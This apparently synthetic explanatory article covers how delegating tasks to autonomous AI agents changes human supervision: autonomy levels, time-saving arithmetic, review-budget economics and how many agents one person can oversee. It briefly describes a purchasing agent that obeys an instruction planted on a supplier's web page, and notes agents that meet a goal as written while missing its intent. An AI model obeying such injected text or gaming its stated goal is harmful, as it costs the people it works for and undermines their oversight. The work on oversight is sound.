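# How delegating tasks to autonomous agents changes human attention and supervision

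## What delegation to an autonomous agent involves

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most recent agents are computer programs built around a large language model, which is trained on text and can also operate other software. A coding agent edits files and runs tests, a browser agent fills in forms, and a customer-service agent changes bookings. Driverless cars and automatic trading programs are also autonomous agents, and people have longer experience with those. Firms, public offices and individuals now give agents whole tasks that last minutes, hours or days, and do something else in the meantime. This frees the time the task would have taken, but it also creates new work, because someone has to give the instructions, answer questions, check the results and fix mistakes.

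Delegation means giving someone or something else a task and the authority to carry it out, while remaining answerable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, stresses that this is more than dividing up a job, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility. People delegated long before computers existed, and they have long faced what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which the person who delegates cannot see everything the delegate does, and the delegate may have other aims. Most current AI agents arguably have no hidden aims, Tomašev and colleagues write, but a badly stated goal can do similar damage when an agent scores well on the goal as written without achieving what the person intended.

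Supervision, or oversight, is everything a person does to keep delegated work on course: instructing the agent, watching it, answering its questions, checking its work, stopping it and repairing its mistakes. It takes attention, which is the limited time and concentration a person has for this and all other work.

A tool that someone uses step by step needs little separate supervision, because they check its output as they work. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code, for example, reads it as it appears. If the programmer hands over the whole program instead, they see the outcome of perhaps hundreds of steps all at once, after the work is done, and have to work out what happened and whether it was right. The same language model can be used in both ways.

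### The role left to the person

How much an agent does alone is partly a matter of choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement, regardless of what it is able to do. A very capable agent that asks before every action therefore has less autonomy than a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the model and its tools constant.

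At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a document on request or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* edits a plan the agent has drafted and divides the steps with it. The user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, but can take over any part at any time. With a *consultant*, the agent plans and does the work and asks for preferences and direction. The user can comment, pause the run or request changes, but can no longer take over. With an *approver*, the agent shows its plan only for information and returns to the user when it gets stuck or needs a password or consent to a consequential action. It chooses the form of the report itself and asks the user to approve it. At the top level, an *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

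Delegation of a whole task begins, roughly, at the consultant level. Most supervision problems begin at the approver level, because it is easy to approve requests without thinking. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among that level's unsolved problems. Some agents have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without asking permission for each step, and a person who switches it on moves most of the way from approver to observer. The levels describe how designers meant an agent to work, but someone who clicks yes to every request without reading it is an observer, whatever the design. Feng and colleagues find only narrow uses for the observer level, such as closed test environments or material so complex that a person's intervention would add errors.

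### Where the supervision goes

An autonomous agent is more valuable the less people have to supervise it, but as they supervise it less, more depends on whatever replaces that supervision. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the reduced-supervision paradox in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. In their account, people still check the agent, but at other times.

Delegation moves some supervision to before the run, when someone must decide which files, accounts or sums of money the agent may use and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system has to keep records that would reveal mistakes, and a person has to be available in case the agent escalates, meaning that it passes a question or decision to a human. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring at this stage can be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Afterwards, someone checks the result and repairs any damage.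 In case of a dispute, the organisation needs to have preserved the evidence and to offer a way to challenge what the agent did. The person complaining is often someone who delegated nothing, such as the second passenger on a booking or a colleague whose record changed overnight.

When an agent buys an airline ticket, the useful moment for a human decision is just before payment, with the exact itinerary, the final price and the travellers' names on the screen. Shi and DiFranzo think a bare "shall I proceed?" may tell the buyer too little, and a confirmation after payment comes too late. Asking at every click would defeat the purpose of delegating and train people to approve requests automatically. The decision deserves more care when nobody can reverse the action. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but an airline may keep the money for a non-refundable ticket.

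Checking an agent's work late carries two further risks. First, the user gets a short summary of a long run, which can leave out the step where something went wrong. Second, the system that did the work also explains it and certifies the result.

Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described records or monitoring, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a way to undo or repair effects, and 1 a way for a person to contest what had happened. One person did the main coding. Companies may also have controls they do not publish, so the counts cannot show how many agents lack a way to undo actions. But the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, so brevity is a less likely explanation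 for the missing descriptions.

Delegating tasks to autonomous agents requires someone to write the agents' standing instructions, set up monitors for them, and check their output. This work of building and maintaining the arrangement is called meta-work.

### Counting the human time

Whether delegation pays, in time, is a matter of subtraction. Net time freed is the time a task would have taken by hand, minus all the human time that goes into supervising and repairing the delegated version:

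*net time freed = time by hand − (instructing + watching + checking + chance of failure × repair)*

The sum counts only human time, so the length of the agent's run doesn't matter if nobody waits for it. The last term is the average repair time per task. If one task in five needs a 60-minute repair, the average is 12 minutes. Here are two cases for a task that takes an hour by hand, where nobody watches the run and a failure means redoing the whole task.

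| Minutes of human time | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 60 | 60 |
| Instructing | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of failure × full redo | 20% × 60 = 12 | 30% × 60 = 18 |
| Net time freed | 33 | −3 |

Checking accounts for 30 of the 36 minutes between the two results, and the somewhat higher failure rate of the agent in the right-hand column accounts for the other 6. The user would lose time in the easy case only if the agent failed more than three times out of four. In the hard case, even an agent that never failed would save just 15 minutes if the user still had to spend 40 minutes checking its work.

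Much therefore depends on how much human time or money it takes to check delegated work, which varies enormously between tasks. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof by itself, whereas Tomašev and colleagues point out that open-ended research requires either a delegate one already trusts or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. They add that when the stakes are high, rigorous monitoring may be so expensive that a human delegate is cheaper.

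The calculation rests on some generous assumptions. One is that the check catches every failure. A user in the easy case who skips the check spends 5 minutes and appears to save 55, but one result in five is then wrong without anyone knowing, and someone, perhaps another person, has to repair it later. Another assumption is that all minutes are equal, although ten one-minute interruptions affect a person trying to concentrate differently from a single ten-minute block. A third is that the user would otherwise have done the task by hand. If the task would have gone undone, delegating it may produce something valuable but frees no time. The calculation also doesn't cover one person with many agents, where the limit is the span of supervision, the number of agents that person can keep usefully at work at once.

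### How long the tasks are

The length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at up to 27 hours for the best public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

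According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it keeps its measurements, a time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work alone. Usage records are the better source for how long agents run in ordinary use. In the sum above, a time horizon is a time by hand that comes with a failure rate of one half. If the user has to redo each failed 27-hour task by hand, redoing adds an average of 13.5 hours per task delegated, so instructing and checking must take less than the remaining 13.5 hours for the user to save any time.

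The gain at work may be smaller than the time horizon suggests. METR times people who, like a new hire or a freelancer, know little about the project beforehand. Someone familiar with it would finish sooner, so delegating the task would save them less time. The tasks on that page also have clear success criteria that a computer can score, which much office work lacks. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, one of which was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's employees found none of the models' designs useful, although the newest models came closer to the bar than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and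 none met the group's standard for an employee.

The length of the time horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

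### Attention and skill

Herbert Simon, the American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, observed in 1971 that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He argued that a new computer or department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An agent that reads two hundred documents and returns one reliable page meets this test, but one that returns forty pages of plausible draft may leave its user busier than before, because somebody must verify each page. However, the short page that saves the reader's attention is also the most likely to omit the decisive step.

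Automation also changes the job of the people who supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator keeps the harder work, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

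Operators usually take over from an automated system when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. But they have had less practice, and both manual skill and knowledge fade without use. They also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it.

Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch. People also check an automated system too little because it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve either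 problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a firm installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, even an attentive operator cannot verify each decision as it happens, and can only judge in a general way whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge argued largely from reasoning and a few early studies, and psychologists have since tested the claims in experiments. Some of the argument does not apply to office work. A pilot may have seconds to respond, while someone who reviews an agent's report the next morning can take as long as they need, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. There are also remedies, such as regular manual work, simulator practice and machines that fail in obvious ways. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are less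 hopeful about remedies, and extend the idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to training, procedures and design.

Of Bainbridge's points about automation, the one about skill applies best to autonomous agents. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the systems of the day were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Many of the people who now check an agent's code or legal drafts also learned the work by doing it, which is part of why their checks take ten minutes rather than forty. If people stop doing the work themselves, checking and repair could become slower over the years even if the agents get no worse.

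## Economic models of how much to delegate and how much to check

The calculation of net time freed treats the amount of checking as fixed, but people choose it. A firm decides how many of an agent's actions someone will review, and the reviewer decides how carefully to check them. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both choices. Their models use very little data, and most of the numbers are illustrative, but they show what these choices depend on and when a sensible person would stop checking.

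### How much to leave unreviewed

The simplest model sets the cost of reviews against the harm they prevent. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the expected cost per action as

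*T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)*

The first term is the firm's spending on reviews and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. The number β measures how far errors spread. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains an instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent obeys and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the same page would have placed one bad order.

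If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review every action if *h* is greater than *c*, and none if it is smaller. If errors do spread, each extra unreviewed action makes the other unreviewed ones more harmful, so it can pay to review some actions and not others. The cost is lowest where the slope of *T* is zero:

*−c + h + 2βh·a = 0, which gives a = (c − h) / (2βh)*

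Suppose the expected harm is 0.3 times the cost of a review and β is 1.5. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so a person should review roughly a fifth of the agent's actions. If the harm is 0.8 times the cost of a review, the best unreviewed share drops to 0.08, and once the harm reaches the cost of a review, it is zero. If the harm is less than a quarter of the cost of a review, the formula gives a share above 1, so the cheapest policy is to review nothing.

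Estimating the harm correctly matters more than choosing the exact share of actions to review. With the harm at 0.3*c*, reviewing a fifth of the actions costs 0.73*c* per action, only slightly less than the 0.75*c* cost of reviewing none. With the harm at 0.8*c*, reviewing none costs 2*c*, about twice as much as the best policy. A firm that assumes the lower harm when the higher one is correct, and so leaves 78% of actions unreviewed, loses 0.58*c* per action. The opposite mistake costs 0.22*c*. With these numbers, a firm that is unsure of the harm should lean towards more review.

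Most firms are probably unsure what share of actions to leave unreviewed because, as Darapaneni and colleagues admit, nobody has estimated the harm per unreviewed action or the rate at which errors spread in a real deployment. The best share is also sensitive to both. Raising the harm from 0.3 to one third of the cost of a review lowers the best unreviewed share from 0.78 to 0.67. The formula also assumes that every review prevents all the harm from an action, so it leaves out the reviewer's choice of how carefully to look.

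### A worker who can skip the check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who does have that choice. The worker delegates a task to an AI system with probability *d* and, after delegating it, spends effort *s* on checking the result, where both numbers run from 0 to 1. Working by hand, the worker succeeds with probability *w*. The AI succeeds with probability *m*. If the AI's output is wrong, the check reveals this with probability φ(*s*), which rises with effort, though each extra bit of effort adds less. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is therefore

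*success = (1 − d)·w + d·m + d·(1 − m)·φ(s)·w*

The three terms are the three ways in which a task can come out right: the worker does it by hand, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then does it correctly. If doing the task by hand costs *C*, checking costs *V*(*s*) and running the AI costs nothing, the worker's cost is

*cost = (1 − d)·C + d·[V(s) + (1 − m)·φ(s)·C]*

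The worker gains from success, loses from failure, and chooses *d* and *s* to maximize expected value after costs. For any given checking effort, both formulas are linear in *d*. If delegating a little is better than delegating nothing, delegating everything is better still, so the best *d* is always either 0 or 1. The worker therefore works by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. A very small change in skill or cost can switch the worker from one of these patterns to another.

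Huang and colleagues' default values are a benefit of 8, a loss of 6, an AI that is right 65% of the time and a worker who is right 75% of the time. Checking effort *s* costs *s*. The chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α stands for skill at checking. The employer has more at stake, with a benefit of 14 and a loss of 12, and bears only 0.3 of the worker's cost. For a worker whose manual cost is 2.5, the model gives these results:

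| | By hand | Poor checker delegates (α = 0.1) | Good checker delegates (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | none needed | 0 | 0.68 |
| Chance of catching an AI error | none needed | 0% | 58% |
| Success | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's cost | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Value to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Value to the employer | 6.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The poor checker doesn't check because the expected return is too low, not because of laziness or overconfidence. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to the worker (the benefit gained plus the loss avoided). Redoing the task works only 75% of the time, which reduces the expected gain to 10.5, and subtracting the 2.5 cost of redoing it leaves 8. Since the AI is wrong 35% of the time, detecting every error would be worth an average of 2.8 per task. The first bit of effort raises the chance of detection at a rate of 2α, so it returns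 5.6α per unit of effort, at a cost of 1. For the poor checker, whose α is 0.1, the return is 0.56, which is less than the cost. Checking is worthwhile only when α exceeds about 0.18.

Workers who check may still check too little for the employer. At the same manual cost, workers with α between about 0.18 and 0.37 do check, but the employer would be better off if they worked by hand. The success rate returns to 75% only when α reaches about 0.47.

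The jumps occur between manual work and delegation. Delegating unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 for the worker. Nearly identical workers can therefore behave in opposite ways. A poor checker whose manual cost is 1.39 does everything by hand, while one whose manual cost is 1.41 delegates everything and succeeds 65% of the time instead of 75%.

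A better AI can lower the success rate for the same reason. Suppose a worker who is poor at checking does a task by hand, with a manual cost of 1 and a 75% success rate. If the AI's success rate improves from 65% to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 in expected success by delegating without checking, which is less than the manual cost saved. The worker then switches to delegating, and the success rate falls to 70%. Training people to check can also backfire if they become just good enough at it to start delegating but still miss most errors.

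An employer who can observe checking could pay for it. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which lowers the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14 in the example above. The poor checker would need a reward of more than 0.44. But effort is hard to observe. Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers, which suggests that someone could easily earn such a reward without looking properly.

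The three patterns hold under most of the changes Huang and colleagues make to the model. If partial delegation is a little cheaper than full delegation, the jumps become steep slopes. If workers overrate the AI, or have too little time to do the task by hand, more of them delegate without checking. The model leaves out learning and the loss of skill, and it assumes that nobody ever changes a correct output to a wrong one.

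The model has barely been tested on real data. As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fit it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's predictions. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15, and the AI by itself did so in 14. Their estimate that this clinician catches 9% of the AI's errors therefore depends on a single case. They also excluded cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI. The clinician spent longer on each case with the AI than without it, and the model shows the AI saving time only because they subtract an estimate of the time spent on the interface.

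### An economy that runs short of checkers

Huang and colleagues treat skill at checking as fixed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider how it might change across a whole economy as AI approaches artificial general intelligence, the ability to do most of what people can do. They compare two costs for every task:

*cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power*

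*cost to check = expert's wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ expert's experience*

The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking the work depends on people and on how soon errors become apparent. A compiler, which translates a program into a form a computer can run, reports some mistakes within milliseconds, but an investor may not know for years whether a start-up was a good investment.

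A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a human worker. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its checking budget, which reflects the task's value. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

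The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues count only agents' work on these tasks as useful output. In the runaway risk zone, agents use resources to produce work that looks right but may be wrong.

Suppose people can check 60 out of 100 tasks at an acceptable cost. If agents can cheaply do half of those 60 and half of the other 40, then 30 tasks are in the safe zone and 20 are in the risky one. If cheaper AI lets agents do all 100, both numbers double, to 60 and 40. Cheaper AI alone never shrinks the safe zone, which gets smaller only if people become worse at checking or their time becomes more expensive.

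Catalini and colleagues expect people to become worse at it, because they learn to check by doing routine work, and agents are taking over the routine work. They call this the missing junior loop. In the model, an economy gains experience through routine work and deliberate practice, and loses it at a constant rate. In the long run,

*experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) ÷ rate of loss*

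Suppose people gain experience only from routine work, without any separate practice. If agents take over half of that work, people's experience eventually halves and, at the same wage, the cost of checking doubles. In the example, people might then be able to check only 40 of the 100 tasks, leaving 60 in the risky zone. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators who had never run a plant by hand, and here it applies to the whole economy. Catalini and colleagues cite a relative fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, though this does not show that anyone has become worse at checking.

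Practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost experience. According to the paper, this has a limit, because if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, an agent can also learn to do it. Experts also face what the paper calls the codifier's curse, in which the corrections they make while checking become training data for the systems that will replace them.

The model also allows checking to become more expensive because the wages of the most experienced people may rise faster than their speed, so hiring a better checker raises the cost of each check. This is hard to reconcile with the missing junior loop, since a loss of experience would then make checks cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on how wages respond when experts become scarce, which the model doesn't determine.

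A firm may skip a check even when it can afford it. Suppose a check costs $30 and prevents an expected loss of $100, of which $80 would fall on customers and strangers. The check is worth doing for society, but the firm saves $10 by skipping it. Careful checking also produces tools and precedents that competitors can use for free. And if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the careful firm has higher costs but can't charge more. Liability rules and compulsory insurance would strengthen the incentive to check by making the firm pay for more of the harm. In the example, the firm would do the check once it had to bear more than 30% of the loss.

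Catalini and colleagues also propose a limit on how much unchecked work to tolerate. They multiply the share of work that departs from what people intended by the share that nobody has reliably checked. If these are 10% and 40%, 4% of agent work is both wrong and unnoticed. If a firm's tolerance for such work is fixed, halving the unchecked share would let it use twice as many agents.

### If machines can do the checking

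In this model, computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of checking them. With enough computing power, agents can then do every task, but people can check no more tasks than before. The prediction that agents will do more work than people can check therefore follows almost immediately from the assumption that checking cannot scale, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

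In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let AI systems check each other, at a cost that also falls as computing power grows. Eventually every task becomes inexpensive to check, and no tasks remain in the runaway risk zone. They consider this an illusion, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. To represent the danger, they multiply the rate at which agents drift away from human intentions by a large penalty, whose size they assumed rather than measured. If the checker and the worker make different mistakes, the penalty is small and the model's predictions are much less pessimistic.

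A mechanical check, such as a program's test suite or a proof checker, need not share an AI model's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can safely produce proofs that people don't understand, because confirming a proof is much easier than finding it. But once a machine can carry out a check, they count the check as part of doing the task. By their definition, human verification is therefore only the checking that machines can't do, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't scale. How much checking that leaves for people is an empirical question, and the answer could change every year.

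Mechanical checks also change the results of the other two models. In the formula for unreviewed actions, if a review takes almost no effort, the best choice is to review everything. In Huang and colleagues' example, if an automatic test caught every error with no effort, good and poor checkers alike would delegate, run the test, and redo by hand the 35% of tasks that the AI gets wrong. Both would succeed 91% of the time, so the gap between them would disappear. The agent could also keep trying until it passes the test. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 65%, three attempts would produce a correct result 96% of the time, without any human effort. In practice, an agent that fails once is more likely to fail again on the same task.

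The remaining job for people is to make sure the test measures the right thing, because a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer wanted. Whoever writes the tests has to anticipate this, but only once for a whole class of tasks, whereas a reviewer has to read each result.

Slow feedback is a stronger reason to expect a shortage of checks, since no computer can make a ten-year investment pay off sooner. But the formula exaggerates the cost. It includes the expert's wage for the entire wait, on the grounds that the expert is responsible for the outcome throughout. Someone who approves an investment in an afternoon can be responsible for many other investments over the same ten years, as an insurer is for thousands of policies, so the cost of bearing each risk is closer to an insurance premium than to ten years' salary.

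A firm has an incentive to skip any check that costs it more than the harm it would itself bear, whether or not the assumption about scaling holds. Cheap mechanical checks weaken this incentive. If the $30 check in the example cost $10, the firm would do it even while bearing only 20% of the loss. The missing junior loop doesn't depend on the scaling assumption either, but it matters only for the tasks that people still have to check.

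### Judgment and effort

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect judgment to be scarcer than checking. In their 2025 model, as summarised by Catalini and colleagues, who disagree with them, AI is a "bicycle for the mind". It replaces the effort and skill of carrying out an idea. People supply the judgment, both in noticing where something could be improved and in knowing which action is best in which circumstances. A machine needs the second kind of judgment spelled out beforehand, while a person can adapt on the spot. As AI gets better at carrying out ideas, this flexible judgment becomes more valuable and full automation becomes less likely.

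Catalini and colleagues raise two objections. They expect agents to acquire judgment too, by simulating the outcomes of different choices, which would shrink the human advantage in flexibility. They also argue that a person who can recognise good work still cannot look at the output of a hundred agents at once.

The objection about numbers is persuasive when a person has to read each result, but not when a machine can check them. A mathematician with a proof checker can trust a hundred proofs without reading them, but still has to decide which theorems are worth proving. In that setting, checking, which Catalini and colleagues treat as the scarce resource, has become abundant, while the judgment that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb emphasize is still scarce. If agents also learn to choose good problems, neither theory leaves people a secure advantage. The two theories also differ on who would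 earn more. Scarce judgment would favor people with good ideas about what to delegate, whereas scarce checking would favor people who can vouch for the results and pay for any errors.

Both theories assume that people will use the abilities they have. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020; also summarised by Catalini and colleagues) ask whether people will make the effort. A worker often has to gather information before making a good decision. If an AI system makes most of the decisions, this information seldom affects the outcome, so the worker stops gathering it and may "fall asleep at the wheel". An organisation can therefore do better by leaving the decision with a person, even if the AI predicts better. It may also have reason not to invest in a more reliable AI.

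Delegating most decisions to a program can produce worse results than delegating all or none of them. Suppose a bank's program decides 85 out of 100 loan applications correctly, while a loan officer gets 88 right after visiting the applicants and 75 right without visits. If the program decides nine cases in ten and the officers no longer think the visits worthwhile, the bank gets 84 right, fewer than with either the program alone or officers who make the visits. The argument fails if the program becomes better than an officer who makes the visits, or if the officers can't learn anything that the program doesn't already take into account.

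Leaving the decision with a person may not be enough to keep that person working. Huang and colleagues' poor checker is free to decide but passes on the AI's answer unread. The bank would also have to make copying the program's answer less attractive to its loan officers than visiting the applicant, perhaps by asking for their own judgment before showing them the program's.

### Where to spend a fixed review budget

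Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a ceiling on the total reviewer hours an organisation should use. They base it on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under certain assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of an expected loss on information security to prevent it. But the cheapest policy under their own formula for reviews can exceed this ceiling. When the harm is 0.8 times the cost of a review, that policy spends 0.92*c* per action to prevent harm that would otherwise come to 2*c*, which is 46%. Gordon and Loeb's result depends on security spending that quickly becomes less effective, whereas the formula assumes that a review prevents all the harm from an action, so the ceiling is a poor guide wherever reviews work reliably.

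There is also a minimum. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of an agent's work that reviewers must look at to reach a quality target:

*smallest share = (target − agent's success rate) ÷ (agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers fix)*

If the agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers fix 65% of the errors they look at, an organisation that wants 80% of the work to be correct has to review 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of it. Reviewing everything would raise the share of correct work only to 84%. To reach 90%, the organisation would need to find a better agent, find better reviewers or do the work by hand.

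Good reviewers can make an agent look more accurate than it is. In another of Azevedo's examples, the agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent no longer needs reviewing, but without reviews only 67% of it would be correct. Azevedo calls this masking. To avoid it, an organisation has to record how often the agent was right before reviewers corrected its work.

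Azevedo's main proposal is to concentrate attention where it improves quality most. The resulting rule assigns the most review to areas where the agent is right about 75% of the time. It assigns about two-thirds as much where the agent is right 95% of the time, because reviewers rarely find errors there, and less than half as much where the agent is right only 30% of the time, because reviewers would mostly be redoing the work. The 75% figure comes from how Azevedo measures the cost of oversight, and the only evidence for the approach is simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful.

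The principle itself is easier to apply directly. For each kind of work, the value of a minute of review is

*chance of an error × chance that the reviewer fixes it × harm avoided ÷ minutes per review*

An office with ten reviewer hours a week might have three kinds of delegated work:

| | Customer replies | Refund decisions | Contract drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 2% | 10% | 30% |
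| Chance that the reviewer fixes it | 90% | 80% | 25% |
| Harm from an error | $10 | $300 | $2,000 |
| Minutes per review | 2 | 5 | 60 |
| Harm prevented per minute | $0.09 | $4.80 | $2.50 |

If there are 60 refund decisions a week, the office should review all of them, which takes five hours, and spend the other five on contracts. This prevents about $2,190 of harm, compared with about $1,480 if it divides the ten hours equally among refunds, contracts and customer replies. The contracts contain the most errors and the most expensive ones, but reviewers miss three-quarters of those errors, so a minute spent on a refund prevents nearly twice as much harm as a minute spent on a contract. It is still worth reviewing a few customer replies at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if the agent got worse at them.

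## How many agents one person can supervise, and what follows for firms and markets

Someone supervising several agents at once has to divide their attention among them, and an agent that stops to ask a question may do nothing until somebody answers. Roboticists modeled this problem mathematically in the early 2000s for people controlling several robots at once. Economists had already made a similar calculation for experts and the workers who bring them problems.

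### The span formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it keeps making acceptable progress after the user turns to something else. The interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again. These two times give the share of the user's time that one robot takes up, and the span of supervision is one divided by that share:

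*share of time = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)*

*span = 1 ÷ share of time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If an agent runs unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, it takes up 5 minutes in every 25, or a fifth of the person's time. One person can therefore supervise up to 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 such agents. By the time the person has spent 5 minutes on each of the other four, the first one needs attention again.

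Supervising one such agent leaves 80% of a person's time free for other work, but supervising five, the most the formula allows, leaves none while they run. Using five is therefore worthwhile only if together they get more done than the person would have done by hand.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot can run unattended for as long as the user needs to deal with the others. Suppose two agents can each work alone for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention, while a third can work for 8 minutes and then needs 2. Together they take up only 60% of the person's time, but the team fails the test because the third agent stands idle for two minutes if the person helps the first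 two one after the other.

The span also depends on what the user counts as acceptable progress. A user with a higher standard has to return to each robot sooner. If the person in the example wants to check each robot every 10 minutes instead of every 20, the span drops from five to three.

Longer runs do not necessarily save attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that could work alone for a long time if the user described the world and the goal in formal logic, but writing that description would take so long that the user would be worse off. A written brief for a software agent can also take too long. If an hour of unattended work requires half an hour of instructions, one person can supervise three agents, fewer than with the 20-minute runs. The interaction time must also include checking. If reading the result properly adds 15 minutes to the 5 minutes of interaction in the example,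 one person can supervise only two agents.

### Queues, switching and unnoticed stops

The formula assumes that agents stop one at a time. In practice, two or three may stop at once, and all but one of them have to wait. The table shows the effect if runs average 20 minutes and interactions average 5, and both vary randomly according to the exponential distribution commonly used in queueing models.

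| Agents | Average number running | Average wait for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 4.0 | 25 minutes |

With perfect timing, four of five agents would be running at any moment, but with random timing the average is 3.2. Doubling the number of agents to ten raises that average by less than one. The person can restart at most 12 agents an hour, so on average no more than four can be running, however many there are. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau, and suggest finding how many robots one person can supervise by adding more until the results stop improving.

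Supervisors can shorten waits a little by sharing agents. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) studies teams of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. If two people share ten of the agents in the example, the average wait is about 4 minutes, compared with 6 if each supervises five. This assumes that either person can take over any agent without needing extra time to learn what it has been doing.

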